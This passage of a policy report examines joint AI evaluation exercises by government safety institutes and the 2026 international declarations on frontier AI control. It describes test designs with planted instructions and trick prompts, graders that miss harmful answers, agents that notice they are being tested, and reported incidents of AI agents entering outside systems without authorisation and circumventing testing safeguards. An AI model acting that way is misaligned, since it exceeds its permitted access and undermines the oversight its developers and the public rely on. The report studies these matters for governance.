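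A company that wants its model to stay below a danger threshold benefits from a carelessly written prompt, while a company that has to reach a minimum standard benefits from a highly polished one. If an agreement lets the tester choose the prompt, that choice determines much of the result.

For the number 80 to mean the same thing everywhere, governments would have to settle at least the following points before anyone ran the test. The rules on the right are invented:

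| What to fix | A possible rule |
|---|---|
| The questions | One version of SQuAD2.0, which every institute downloads from the same place |
| The model | The exact version that the developer will release, without the compression that some hosts use to save computing power |
| The prompt | Detailed instructions and step-by-step reasoning, with the full wording in an annex |
| The settings | The same limit on answer length and the same degree of randomness |
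| The scoring | One shared program extracts and marks the answers |
| Close results | The model has crossed the threshold if its score plus the margin of error is 80 or more |
| Conflicting results | The highest valid score counts |

The rule on prompts is the hardest to get right. A fixed wording makes results easy to compare across countries, but a prompt that suits Llama may suit another model badly and make it look less capable than it is. *Best Practice*, published in July 2026 by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, says evaluators should always mark answers in the same way. Whether they should also generate the answers in the same way depends on what they want to learn. To find out what a model can do, they may have to give each model the prompt that suits it best.

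Governments could fix how much effort each institute puts into its prompt instead of fixing the prompt's wording. For example, they might let each institute spend forty hours improving its prompt on practice questions and then count the highest score. With the pilot's scores, Llama would cross the threshold in all three countries under this rule, but in none if every institute had to use the British prompt. Either rule would make the institutes agree, but on opposite decisions about the model. Negotiators therefore can't settle on a threshold of 80 and leave the method to technicians, because the method determines how strict that threshold is.

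The pilot teams drew some of these conclusions themselves. They discussed preregistration, a practice from other sciences, in which they would agree on the method before collecting data. They also recommended reporting the range of scores that different prompts produce. A range describes the model more fully than one number does, but a threshold still needs a rule for ranges that include it. For example, a threshold of 80 would fall within Llama's range on SQuAD2.0, which ran from 73.3 to 82.7.

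### Ten languages and several ideas of harm

Only the American institute ran the pilot's language benchmark. Llama did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili, but the testers had given it solved examples in English even when the question was in another language. Members concluded that they needed native speakers and built the next exercise around them. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) dates that exercise to 10 February 2025, the day the Paris summit opened.

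*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how government institutes jointly tested two downloadable models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages, including English, French, Mandarin, Kiswahili and Telugu. Singapore ran the tests, and the other institutes helped to translate more than 6,000 prompts and judge the answers. In the full English set, 251 prompts tried to trick a model into ignoring its rules, 148 concerned privacy, and 100 each concerned violent crime, non-violent crime and intellectual property. A third model marked each answer as acceptable or unacceptable, and people then checked its decisions.

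The human annotators found 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable on average and 73.7% of the other's. Vij and colleagues do not reveal which model got which score. The models were usually a little safer in English, and in every language they stayed within about 10 to 15 points of their English results. They were weakest against attempts to trick them. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one of them responded acceptably to these only about half the time. On privacy, the models did worse in English than in other languages. A regulator who tested only in English would therefore have been somewhat too optimistic about most harms and too pessimistic about privacy.

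The results also depended on who marked the answers. The grader model's marks differed from those of human annotators on 18.9% of the Japanese answers, 15.0% of the Telugu ones and 10.6% of the Mandarin ones. In the most common kind of disagreement, the tested model gave a warning and then harmful information, and the grader accepted the answer because of the warning. In one case, a user had a lock of hair from a named man at a known address and asked whether it could be used for a DNA test. The tested model explained what condition the hair must be in and advised consulting a lawyer. The grader rated this answer as factual and suitably cautious, but the human annotator thought it helped the user to violate the man's privacy.

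If a grader disagrees with people on 18.9% of answers, the overall score could be wrong by as much as 18.9 percentage points, but only if all the errors go in the same direction. An error that large could matter more than any of the prompting choices in the pilot. The human judgments were also imperfect, since most languages had few annotators and some annotators changed their minds when they saw the same answer again.

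For the exercise, the Canadian institute assessed the Cantonese answers from the standpoint of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. One prompt was meant to test whether a model would help someone infringe the copyright in T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, but that copyright expired in Canada at the start of 2016, fifty years after the poet's death. The request was therefore legal in Canada, and the prompt could not test whether a model would help someone break the law there. The same help could still be illegal in a country that protects works for seventy years after the author's death. Better translation cannot fix this, so governments would have to leave such prompts out of a shared test or accept that the correct answer differs between countries.

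This difficulty is probably smaller for severe risks, since helping someone make a biological weapon is illegal almost everywhere. But language still matters there, because people can ask for that help in any language.

### Agents: more ways for a test to go wrong

The Network published its largest exercise in July 2025 to accompany a meeting in Vancouver (European Commission, *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise*, 2025). It tested agents, AI systems that plan and carry out tasks using tools such as email or a web browser. Nine of the ten members took part. The list of participants omits the United States, as it did for the language exercise, although the hacking tests used an American version of one benchmark.

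Singapore led one half of the exercise, on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, set out the three situations the testers used:

- **A malicious request.** The user asks for something harmful, such as finding a fake passport. The agent should refuse.
- **A planted instruction.** The user asks for something harmless, but a file or web page the agent opens contains an order to send private data to a stranger. The agent should ignore the order.
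- **A risky but innocent request.** The user asks the agent to post tweets from a file, and one of them contains a password. The agent should leave it out or ask what to do.

The testers gave two models 156 tasks in each of nine languages. The tools were simulated, so nobody could lose real money or data. The larger model passed about 46% of the tasks on average, with scores ranging from 33% to 57% depending on the language. The smaller model passed about 23%. These scores are far below those in the language exercise, but the two exercises also used different models and tasks.

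A low pass rate here can have causes other than dangerous behavior. An agent failed a malicious task by doing any part of it, but it could fail an innocent one by refusing it or by being unable to work the tools. In English, agents failed to carry out about 30% of the innocent tasks. An incompetent agent and a dangerous one could therefore get the same score, and a threshold based on the pass rate would not distinguish them. Seah and colleagues recommend separate pass rates for each situation.

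Two other models graded what the agents did. They disagreed with human annotators in about 23% and 28% of cases, according to *International joint testing exercise*, a summary by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). The rates ranged from 15% to 41% across languages. The graders were usually too lenient. For instance, they classed a request to move money out of stolen accounts as harmless. When an agent began a harmful task and then stopped to ask a question, people marked it as a failure because it had already started to comply. Some graders passed it because it had not finished. In Mandarin, however, both graders were stricter than the people, so testers cannot correct for leniency just by subtracting a few points.

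Some agents also noticed that the situation was artificial. One was asked to invent an identity and use it to apply for a US social security number. It complied, then described the work as an exercise and cautioned against doing this in real life. The testers found at least seven such cases in English alone. These cases are hard to interpret because the agent may have behaved worse than usual, believing nothing was at stake, or it may have added an excuse to something it would have done anyway.

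The British institute led the other half of the exercise, which tested hacking. Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office gave two downloadable models security puzzles in which the agent has to find a hidden piece of text. They used 79 puzzles from a benchmark called Intercode and 40 professional-level ones from another called Cybench. Each model had ten attempts at every puzzle, and the institutes then changed one condition at a time.

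The choice of benchmark affected the scores most. With the standard prompt, Model E solved 67.5% of the Intercode puzzles and 10.5% of the Cybench ones, and Model F solved 56.5% and 8.2%. If a declaration set a threshold at "half of the tasks in a recognised hacking benchmark", both models would cross it on Intercode but fall far short on Cybench.

Counting attempts differently can also change the score. Model F solved 45 of the 79 Intercode puzzles on some attempts but not others, and Model E did so for 39. A puzzle solved once in ten attempts adds a tenth of a point if the score averages all attempts, but a full point if one success is enough. The second method may suit a security threshold better, because a hacker who can try again without getting caught needs to succeed only once.

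Other conditions had less effect than the testers expected. Doubling an agent's budget of tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes) from 2.5 million to 5 million produced almost no extra successes. Removing one of the agents' tools greatly increased the effort they needed but lowered their scores only slightly, since they mostly found a way around the loss. The British institute warned that stronger models might make better use of a larger token budget. The Network's guidance cites later British work in which larger budgets did produce more successes on hacking tasks, so a budget that is large enough for one generation of models may be too small for the next.

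Faults in the test environment were another source of error. A keyword search of the Intercode transcripts found signs of them in 13% of Model E's failed attempts and 40% of Model F's. In one puzzle, the instructions gave a file's name as "encrypt.txt" instead of "encrypt.py", which directly caused four out of ten attempts to fail. In another, the agent needed a file from the internet but could not reach it. A keyword search is crude, and an agent that met a fault might have failed anyway. Seah and colleagues think that more capable models would probably have found another way. Still, such faults usually make a model look weaker than it is, which is the more dangerous kind of error when scores are compared with a threshold.

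The written accounts also disagree about which model was sensitive to randomness. Seah and colleagues found that Model E did worse as the testers increased the randomness of its output, while Model F was hardly affected. The British summary reverses the two models. This looks like a mix-up of labels, which does no harm in a study of methods, but in a report that decided whether a company could release a model, the same mistake could lead a regulator to restrict the wrong one.

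None of the three exercises was meant to measure the severe risks that ministers named in Seoul. *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025), from the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, explains that the Network wanted to improve methods, not rank models. This was a sensible start, because easy tests on public models let the institutes share everything they found. But the institutes still have not published a joint result on biological weapons or on models that evade human oversight, which are harder to measure than skill at school mathematics.

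### What the members agreed on in February 2026

The San Diego meeting led to a list of points on which the members agreed, published shortly before the New Delhi summit. According to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, evaluators should:

- decide what an evaluation is for before they run it;
- report their methods and choices so that others can repeat the work;
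- aim for a model's best performance or its everyday performance, depending on the purpose;
- check the quality of their results, for example by reading transcripts;
- describe each evaluation separately, including the elicitation;
- explain the main findings in terms that non-specialists can understand;
- include estimates of uncertainty and make the test resemble real use;
- take different languages and cultures into account.

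Several of these points come directly from the joint exercises. Readers can explain the gap between the pilot teams' SQuAD2.0 scores, 73.3 and 82.7, only because the teams also published a description of their elicitation. The members agreed on how to describe differences in method but did not commit to removing them.

The institutes were still far from setting thresholds, as their open questions show. Members had not agreed on whether evaluators should use risk models, which explain how what an evaluation measures could lead to real harm. Some doubted that every evaluation needs one, since a score on a public benchmark may not measure risk. That is reasonable for a mathematics test, but a threshold for severe risk needs some explanation of why a score of 80 is dangerous and a score of 60 is not. Members also left open what evaluators should test first when money and time are short, how much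 they should publish, how uniform their reports should be, and how to test a complete AI system and not just the model inside it.

The British government emphasises trust when it describes this work, while NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) says the United States takes part to promote innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". NIST, the American standards agency that houses CAISI, calls the consensus "preliminary" and notes that much of it matches CAISI's own draft guidance. The work lets the United States shape how other countries test models without accepting a common rule about the results, which would fit its rejection of global governance in New Delhi the same month.

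### The July 2026 best-practice document

The Network completed its first guidance document in July 2026, when members met in Seoul. It is a practical manual for third-party evaluators, the outside organisations that test models for governments and businesses. Much of its advice would have prevented problems that the institutes had run into themselves.

The Network gives its most detailed advice on elicitation. Evaluators who improve a prompt by trying it on the test questions may end up with one that works only on those questions. The Network therefore advises them to split the questions into three separate sets. With a benchmark of 1,000 questions, an evaluator might use five to explore how the model behaves, about 750 to refine the prompt, and the remaining 245 or so for the reported score. Nobody should look at the last set until the prompt is final.

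Evaluators should also record the settings that affect a score: how random the output is, how much reasoning the model does, which company hosts it and whether its safeguards are on. They should run several trials, compare automatic graders with human judges on a representative sample, and start with small runs to catch faults. Comparing results with the developer's published scores can reveal a problem, and might have alerted Singapore to its low GSM8K result. The Network also warns that models may cheat, for instance by finding the answers online, or behave differently because they detect that they are being tested.

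The three pilot institutes could have followed all this advice and still reported three different scores on SQuAD2.0. Evaluators must justify and record their prompts, but they may choose them to suit their own objectives. This freedom is useful for research, where evaluators can use different prompts to study different questions, but it doesn't give governments a common measurement on which to base a threshold.

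The document covers only automated evaluations, in which a program or another model marks the answers, and it assumes that evaluators will use existing tests. The summary in the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026) has a plain list of what is outside its scope. Most of the evidence that the Seoul severe risks call for is on that list:

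| Question that the Seoul wording raises | Evidence that would help to answer it | In the 2026 document? |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model know facts that are useful for making a weapon? | Automated question sets | Yes |
| Does it "meaningfully assist" a person who wants to make one? | Human uplift studies and assessment by experts | No |
| Do its safeguards withstand attack? | Red-teaming, in which testers try to break them | No |
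| Can it copy itself without approval? | Tests of agents | No |
| Does it tend to deceive people? | Propensity evaluations | No |
| Is the result bad enough to count as severe? | Interpretation of results | No |

The last row is the most important for thresholds, because governments that set a threshold are agreeing in advance on how to interpret a result. In 2024 the members named common approaches to interpreting tests as a priority, but their first guidance document does not cover interpretation.

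The Network started with automated evaluations for practical reasons. They are cheap to repeat on a large scale and treat different models consistently, and new evaluators will probably run them first. Other organisations had also already published advice on agents and uplift studies. The members suggest combining several methods and say they may cover the others later. Automated tests can also help evaluators decide whether to run a costly uplift study. If a model knows almost nothing about viruses, there is little point in recruiting volunteers for one.

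Those reasons are sound, but the Network itself points out that evaluators who automate tend to measure what a machine can mark easily, which may not be what they wanted to know. Governments could do the same if institutes agree on how to run question sets years before they agree on uplift studies. Ministers who want a threshold may then base it on question sets simply because those are ready.

Three members published papers on the open questions at the same time, and UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises them. Singapore's institute discussed how to test complete systems in realistic conditions. Canada's argued for openness about an evaluation's purpose and method, but would withhold sensitive material such as test questions on weapons. Withholding it would limit who could check a threshold for biological risk, since outsiders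 would know how the test worked without seeing the sensitive questions.

The French institute's paper comes closest to the missing step. It recommends that evaluators with limited resources first establish what decision their work will inform, who will make it and which results would change what happens next. An evaluator who writes down the answers has begun to define a threshold and a response. But the paper is advice on how to use limited time well, and it doesn't commit any government to act on a result.

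The members plan to work next on more best practices, especially for agents. Governments have since given the Network a role in the Paris Declaration of November 2026.

### Access to the same model

The joint tests used models that any institute could download, apart from some closed models in the agent exercise. The most capable models are mostly closed, so an institute can test them before release only if the developer agrees. In September 2026, access to such models became an open dispute between two members of the Network. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reported that the White House wanted American officials to review new OpenAI and Anthropic models before the British institute tested them, "because they're American companies". *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) cited reports that the British institute would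 not get access, and noted that Anthropic had declined to submit a model for the second time within a month.

A country may have good security reasons to examine a powerful model before sharing it with an ally. But if Britain receives a model only after the American review, or after the model's release, the two institutes may test different versions with different safeguards. Britain might also discover only after a model is on the market that it has crossed a threshold. To solve both problems, governments would have to agree on who receives which version of a model and when, as well as on prompts and scoring.

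## The autumn 2026 statements: the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models and the Paris Declaration

On 21 September 2026, seven months after the New Delhi summit, leaders from twenty countries and the European Commission published the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, which brought thresholds back into international declarations. The Call raised the possibility of an international institution that would "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". On 9 November, a smaller and partly different group of governments signed the Paris Declaration on AI safety and security, this time together with AI companies. The Paris Declaration, which is separate from the Paris summit statement of February 2025, made firmer promises than the Call but again left out thresholds.

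### Break-ins by AI agents and warnings from the industry

By early September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had both reported that their AI agents had entered outside computer systems without authorisation (Helsinki Times, *OpenAI and Anthropic incidents fuel pressure for AI regulation*, 2026). Later that month, OpenAI confirmed that its agents had also accessed websites of the US Department of Commerce and the Securities and Exchange Commission (Görgen, *The AI "owners" are in and out of control*, 2026). This confirmation came too late to influence the Call but was public well before the Paris meeting.

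In July, more than 1,100 employees and executives of leading AI companies had also called for an international framework that could deliberately slow development if the risks outpaced human oversight (Hsiao, 2026, *AI researchers urge international safeguards*). The heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a plan for regulation the same month. All three wanted independent testing and a US-led body, though they disagreed about the US government's role (Constantin, 2026, *AI’s biggest rivals converge on AI regulation*). In September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned and accused the leading companies of "gambling with our lives".

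Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, thought governments were being unusually patient with AI companies. He told the news agency NTB that if three heads of arms companies had said they were losing control of their products, the government would have stepped in (Digi.no, *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet*, 2026). Støre began contacting other leaders. *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls*, a Wall Street Journal report by Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson (2026), describes a text message to Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, who replied within ten minutes, "Of course. We're in." Lipson had this kind of speed in mind as an advantage of informal agreements.

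### The leaders' three demands

Støre and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, led the initiative. The full text is in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), and the leaders address each demand to a different group:

- **Companies** should develop transparent safety protocols that include "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and independent evaluation, and should give qualified evaluators enough access to assess the risks.
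- **Governments and regional organisations** should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and make sure that countries in every region have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
- **UN member states** should build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution" that can set standards, enable verification and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold.

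The signatories "call for" measures throughout, so they promise nothing. Because they lead the governments of UN member states, they are partly calling on themselves, but none specified what they would do first.

It is unclear what the leaders mean by "mandatory" testing. A test is normally mandatory because a law requires it, but the leaders want companies to put mandatory testing into their own protocols. They may mean only that a company's internal rules should require its staff to run the tests, which would add little to what companies had already promised in Seoul. If they mean a legal requirement, they could propose one in their own countries without waiting for the companies.

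Even a legal requirement to test models before deployment would not address harm that a model causes during testing or while only the company's own staff are using it. The leaders list AI systems "circumventing testing safeguards" among the recent incidents, which seems to refer to models that developers were still testing.

### A threshold that triggers a meeting

In Seoul, ministers had planned to identify the thresholds at which a model's risk would be severe without safeguards. The September leaders instead wanted thresholds to signal when states should meet. They did not choose a capability, a test or a level, or say who would. Stubb was more definite in the accompanying press release, the President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026), urging UN members to act so that the world would have institutions able to do these things. The joint text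 only invites them to "explore" the idea.

A meeting is a mild response, but it may be the one governments could most easily accept. If the new institution adopted the invented hospital test, for example, its members could be required to meet within two weeks whenever a model took full control of three of the ten simulated networks. A government that would never let an international body ban one of its companies' models might still agree to discuss one. Because crossing the threshold would not automatically restrict anyone, negotiators could set it low enough to give early warning, with less worry about false alarms.

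The arrangement would work only if the institution learned of the test result, so developers or national institutes would have to report it, and somebody would have to check that they did. Governments would also have to decide what happens to the model between the test result and their meeting. If the developer published the model's weights in that time, anyone could download them, and governments could not recall them when they met.

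### What the Paris signatories promised

President Macron hosted the November meeting at the Élysée Palace on the opening day of the Paris Peace Forum. About fifty people, including the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic, took part, many by video. Governments and companies signed the same text, whereas in Seoul and New Delhi they had made their pledges in separate ones. Some of the commitments in the Paris text apply to everyone, and others only to "policy makers" or "developers".

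The Paris Declaration lists the earlier work it builds on: the Hiroshima Process, the Seoul company commitments, the Group of Seven's meeting on AI at Evian in June 2026, a UN Security Council meeting in September and the Call for Control. It omits the Seoul ministers' plan to identify thresholds. The word "threshold" does not appear in the declaration, although five of the nine signatory governments had signed the Call seven weeks earlier.

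The table goes through the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) clause by clause. It has no column for deadlines because the declaration sets no deadlines, even though the signatories stress the "urgency" of "tangible and immediate results".

| Clause | Who is bound | How firmly | What softens it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common framework for evaluation and risk management | Governments, researchers and developers | "are committed to establishing" | Builds on "existing frameworks" |
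| Publishing evaluation results in a standard format | All signatories | "agree to publish" | Only "non-sensitive findings" |
| Complying with safety standards | All signatories | "commit to ensure strict compliance" | Only standards that national authorities have "established or recognized" |
| Liability for large-scale damage | Governments | "recognize the need" for clear legal frameworks | A stated aim is legal certainty for AI companies |
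| Disclosing capabilities, limitations and known risks | Developers | "commit to disclose" | No audience or level of detail |
| Evaluation by independent experts | Developers | Commit to "support" it | "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk"; "consistent with existing practices and arrangements" |
| Shutdown mechanisms | Developers | "commit to implement" | Only for operations "within their control" |
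| Removal of safeguards by users | Developers | "acknowledge the risk" | Must preserve the benefits of open models |
| Internal governance | Developers | "committed to working on" a clear structure | No standard for the result |
| Sharing information on serious incidents | All signatories | "recognize the value" | Will explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help" |
| Channels for whistleblowers | Governments | "commit to offer" | Concerns must be about "systemic risks" and have reasonable grounds |

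### A common framework for evaluation

The list of dangers that the framework should focus on is more complete than Seoul's. It covers misuse for hacking and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, as well as growing autonomy, misalignment (a model acting against its developers' intentions) and loss of control. Seoul ministers left out hacking and nuclear and radiological weapons, and the New Delhi signatories named no risks. The summer's incidents probably explain much of the change.

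The signatories promise to publish results in a standard format "to ensure comparability". This is useful, but the Network's joint tests showed that a common format would not make the results comparable. That would require shared methods, which the signatories expect the framework to include eventually.

They also limited publication to "non-sensitive" findings without specifying who decides what is sensitive. There are good reasons to withhold the details of a test on biological weapons. A developer or government could still publish the conclusion, for example that the model gave novices no significant help, but the text does not require this. The shared public repository may therefore contain mostly results on the less dangerous capabilities.

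The signatories recognise that the Network of testing institutes "can play" a role in making methods and results more comparable. Only four of the Network's ten members (Britain, Canada, France and Japan) had signed the declaration by 10 November. The other six, including the United States, have not agreed to help build the framework.

### National standards and shutdown mechanisms

The declaration's strongest promise is to "ensure strict compliance" with safety standards throughout a model's life, with oversight by national authorities and independent evaluation by third parties. This is still low on Abbott and colleagues' scales of obligation and precision, but it does involve some delegation, because authorities will write the standards and signatory companies have promised in advance to follow them. That promise would cover a threshold if Norway's regulator ever set one.

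The clause's effect depends largely on which authority counts as "competent". Suppose a company trains a model in California and sells it in Norway, and Norway has a strict standard while the United States has none. Norwegians would expect the company to follow their standard, at least for what it sells there. The company could reply that a foreign regulator has no say over training in California. The clause can support either view, and another company might have no standard to comply with.

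The declaration is inconsistent on independent evaluation. Its general clause requires "credible, competent and independent third-party evaluation" with no exceptions, but its clause on developers commits them only to support such evaluation where appropriate and in line with existing arrangements. A company that has never let outsiders test a model before release could cite the developers' clause and claim that its existing arrangement is to have no outside testing. Critics could respond by citing the general clause, and nobody has the authority to settle the dispute.

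Developers also commit to put in place mechanisms to restrict, pause or shut down a model, "including during training and internal use". This clause is therefore broader than the September demand for testing before deployment, and more relevant to the incidents. But the companies did not set a threshold for using these mechanisms. Two developers with working mechanisms could both keep the commitment yet respond differently to an agent that starts probing an outside company's network during a training run. One might stop the run at the first unauthorised connection, while the other might let it continue for days to study the behaviour.

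The words "within their control" exclude copies of a model that other people run. This matters for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, because the developer cannot switch off a copy on somebody else's computer. Users can also alter such a model to stop it refusing dangerous requests, a technique called abliteration. Developers "acknowledge" this risk but make no promise about it. Some of them publish open models, and the clause protects that practice by mentioning its benefits for research, innovation and safety.

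The liability clause could help either victims or companies. In it, governments recognise that the law should clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage, including across borders, both to protect those affected and to give AI companies "legal certainty for their economic development". Making developers pay for all the damage would provide certainty, but so would capping what they pay. Six weeks before the Paris meeting, Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute had warned governments against "building a liability shield" for AI companies (Brakel (2026), in *We must pressure AI companies*), which the clause neither does nor rules out.

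### Incident reports and whistleblowers

The section on incidents begins by stating that governments, researchers and developers "are committed to" information sharing, reporting and early warning systems, but the details are much weaker. The signatories "recognize the value" of agreeing on how to classify incidents and of sharing timely information about serious ones, and they will explore whether a new mechanism would help. They set no deadline for reporting, so a company could take three months to tell a government about a break-in without violating a specific commitment.

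The drafting is ambitious in what signatories want to share, which includes "material precursor signals of serious harm" as well as incidents. One example would be an agent's failed attempt to enter a bank's network. Aviation safety relies heavily on similar reports because near misses are more common than accidents and reveal the same faults. For AI, the signatories would first have to agree on what counts as a signal, which means setting another threshold, this time for when to report rather than when to stop.

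The whistleblower clause is the easiest in the declaration to check. Governments "commit to offer secure and confidential channels" so that employees and others can raise concerns without fear of legal or professional retaliation, and in a year anyone will be able to see whether Norway or Japan has such a channel. Protecting the people who use it is harder. If an employee in California loses their job after reporting a concern to a British office, mainly American law will determine whether the dismissal is lawful, and the United States has not signed the declaration.

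### Who signed and who stayed away

Both lists stayed open, so the number of signatories depends on the date:

| Text and date | Governments | Other signatories and supporters |
|---|---|---|
| Call for Control, 21 September | 20 countries | European Commission |
| Call for Control, 22 September | 21 countries | European Commission |
| Paris Declaration, 9 November | 6 | 10 companies and 4 civil society groups |
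| Paris Declaration, 10 November | 9 | 9 companies |

The original list for the Call had 20 countries: Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 a day later and named the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India as prominent absentees.

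France, Japan and Britain then signed the Paris Declaration, along with Sierra Leone and five countries from the September list: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway. Britain had been absent in September, although its prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that same week that he wanted to broker a global agreement on AI during Britain's coming presidency of the G20, a group of major economies. Fifteen of the original September countries, including Germany, Singapore and Kenya, were not on the Paris list on 10 November. That may reflect whom Macron invited more than any objection to the text.

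The nine companies on the Dutch list are Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), a version from the day of the meeting, also includes the Japanese company Sakana AI, and lists four civil society groups, including Yoshua Bengio's LawZero and the French organisation SaferAI. It is unclear why Sakana AI is missing from the Dutch list.

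The wording changed too. Canada's version demands immediate results in "transparency, incident reporting and risk management". The Dutch version and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) also list "verification", which was probably added late. None of the commitments explains who would verify what.

Google and Meta did not sign, although both had joined the Seoul commitments and the White House accord. Of the accord's six companies, only OpenAI and Anthropic signed in Paris. No Chinese developer is on either list. Google and Meta do not appear to have explained their absence publicly, and their absence alone does not show that they objected to a particular clause.

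The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the Paris discussions, but the United States did not sign the Paris Declaration (Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*). This fits the position it took in New Delhi, where it rejected global governance. In September, Støre complained that he had heard President Trump say that only beating China mattered. China, by contrast, is not opposed to international oversight within the UN, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026). The declaration is not a UN text, which may have been one obstacle for China.

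### Reactions to the two texts

Brakel said the September proposal for an international institution and an offer from the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI to accept on-site inspectors were together an excellent first step. But he wanted binding oversight, and he wanted governments to press companies to limit recursive self-improvement (using AI to build more capable AI) until researchers have made it safe. He also asked governments to invest in technology that can verify how AI chips are used, so that the United States and China could one day check each other's compliance. That last request deals with a problem neither text addresses, which is that two rivals won't accept limits on training if each suspects the other of cheating.

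More than 60 civil society organisations and experts have gone further and called for a global moratorium on frontier AI, according to the Business and Human Rights Centre's *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium*. A moratorium would simplify the threshold question, because governments would only have to define frontier AI, but it would also require agreement from the two countries least likely to give it.

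After the Paris meeting, Macron wrote that "everyone" had made commitments on evaluation, incident alerts and the responsibility of developers. He overstated the agreement, since the American Treasury secretary had been in the discussion and his government had committed to nothing. Organisations that worry about the same dangers disagreed about whether such a text is worth having. According to Stanciuc, the French safety group CeSIA complained that it was too weak, and the signatories had indeed agreed on no shared limits for risk. LawZero and SaferAI supported the declaration.

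### Oslo and Bridgetown

Soon after signing the Paris Declaration, Britain and Norway signed a statement of intent in Oslo on 12 November that covers computing power, defence, AI security and international governance (Cabinet Office, *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). They will also explore testing AI systems jointly (Teige, *Norway and Britain’s AI Pact*, 2026). This could help Norway, which isn't a member of the Network, learn from one of the most experienced testing institutes. Norway will also make frontier AI safety its main priority when it chairs Nordic-Baltic digital cooperation in 2027 (Nordic Defence Sector, *Norway to put frontier AI safety first as Nordic digital chair*, 2026). Neither plan includes a threshold so far, but a few like-minded countries might agree on one more easily than ninety would.

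On 23 November a Special Summit on AI Safety in Barbados ended with the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity. Its main request is for governments, businesses, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in the ability of poorer countries to build and use AI, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Participants proposed regional pools of AI chips that would give every country a basic level of computing power. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, said participants had also urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control.

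Computing power matters for risk assessment because a country needs chips and trained staff to run its own tests. Without them, it has to trust results from the developer or from a richer government. The September leaders made a similar point when they asked for "trusted evaluation" in all regions.

### The UN bodies and a one-year deadline

At the close of the Bridgetown summit, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states to develop a multilateral framework for AI risks within a year and to establish independent, credible oversight. He wanted shared ways to evaluate powerful systems and more openness about serious incidents and near misses. Governments have until about November 2027, the first clear deadline on this subject since the Seoul ministers aimed for proposals before the Paris summit, but Guterres cannot compel them to meet it.

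The UN already has two bodies that deal with AI, which the General Assembly created in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 expert members who assess the evidence but are not allowed to prescribe policy. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting at which governments and others exchange views. The Assembly scheduled the first meeting for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for New York in 2027.

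The panel and the Dialogue are presumably among the "existing international mechanisms" on which the September leaders want to build. They could do part of the proposed institution's work. The panel could advise on whether the evidence shows that models have reached a given capability, and the Dialogue could bring states together to discuss it. But neither body can inspect developers, and an annual meeting is too slow if a model crosses a threshold in March and a decision is needed in April.

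The Security Council has far more power, since its decisions can bind all member states. It met to discuss AI on 23 September, after France pressed it to focus on AI and security. But any of its five permanent members, which include the United States and China, can veto a decision. Brookings' July briefing, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026), had already found the two countries moving further apart. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute welcomed the calls for pacing and coordination in the September speeches at the UN, but wanted "practical solutions" (Aguirre (2026), in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*).

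Carney has proposed a separate global "technology stability" body to help set norms and constraints. If a few willing governments founded it, it could act faster than the whole UN, but it would be missing the same governments as the Paris Declaration. Governments that want to meet Guterres's deadline have at least three chances to negotiate in 2027: the AI summit in Geneva, the Dialogue in New York and Britain's G20 presidency.

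## Two binding instruments for comparison: the EU AI Act and the Council of Europe convention

Governments that negotiate on AI in 2027 can draw on two binding instruments. One is a treaty from the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member countries that is separate from the European Union. The other is the EU's AI Act, a law enforced by a regulator. The treaty sets no threshold, so a binding text does not necessarily contain one. The AI Act sets an exact threshold in computing power, but developers choose most of the thresholds for dangerous capabilities.

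### What the Council of Europe convention requires

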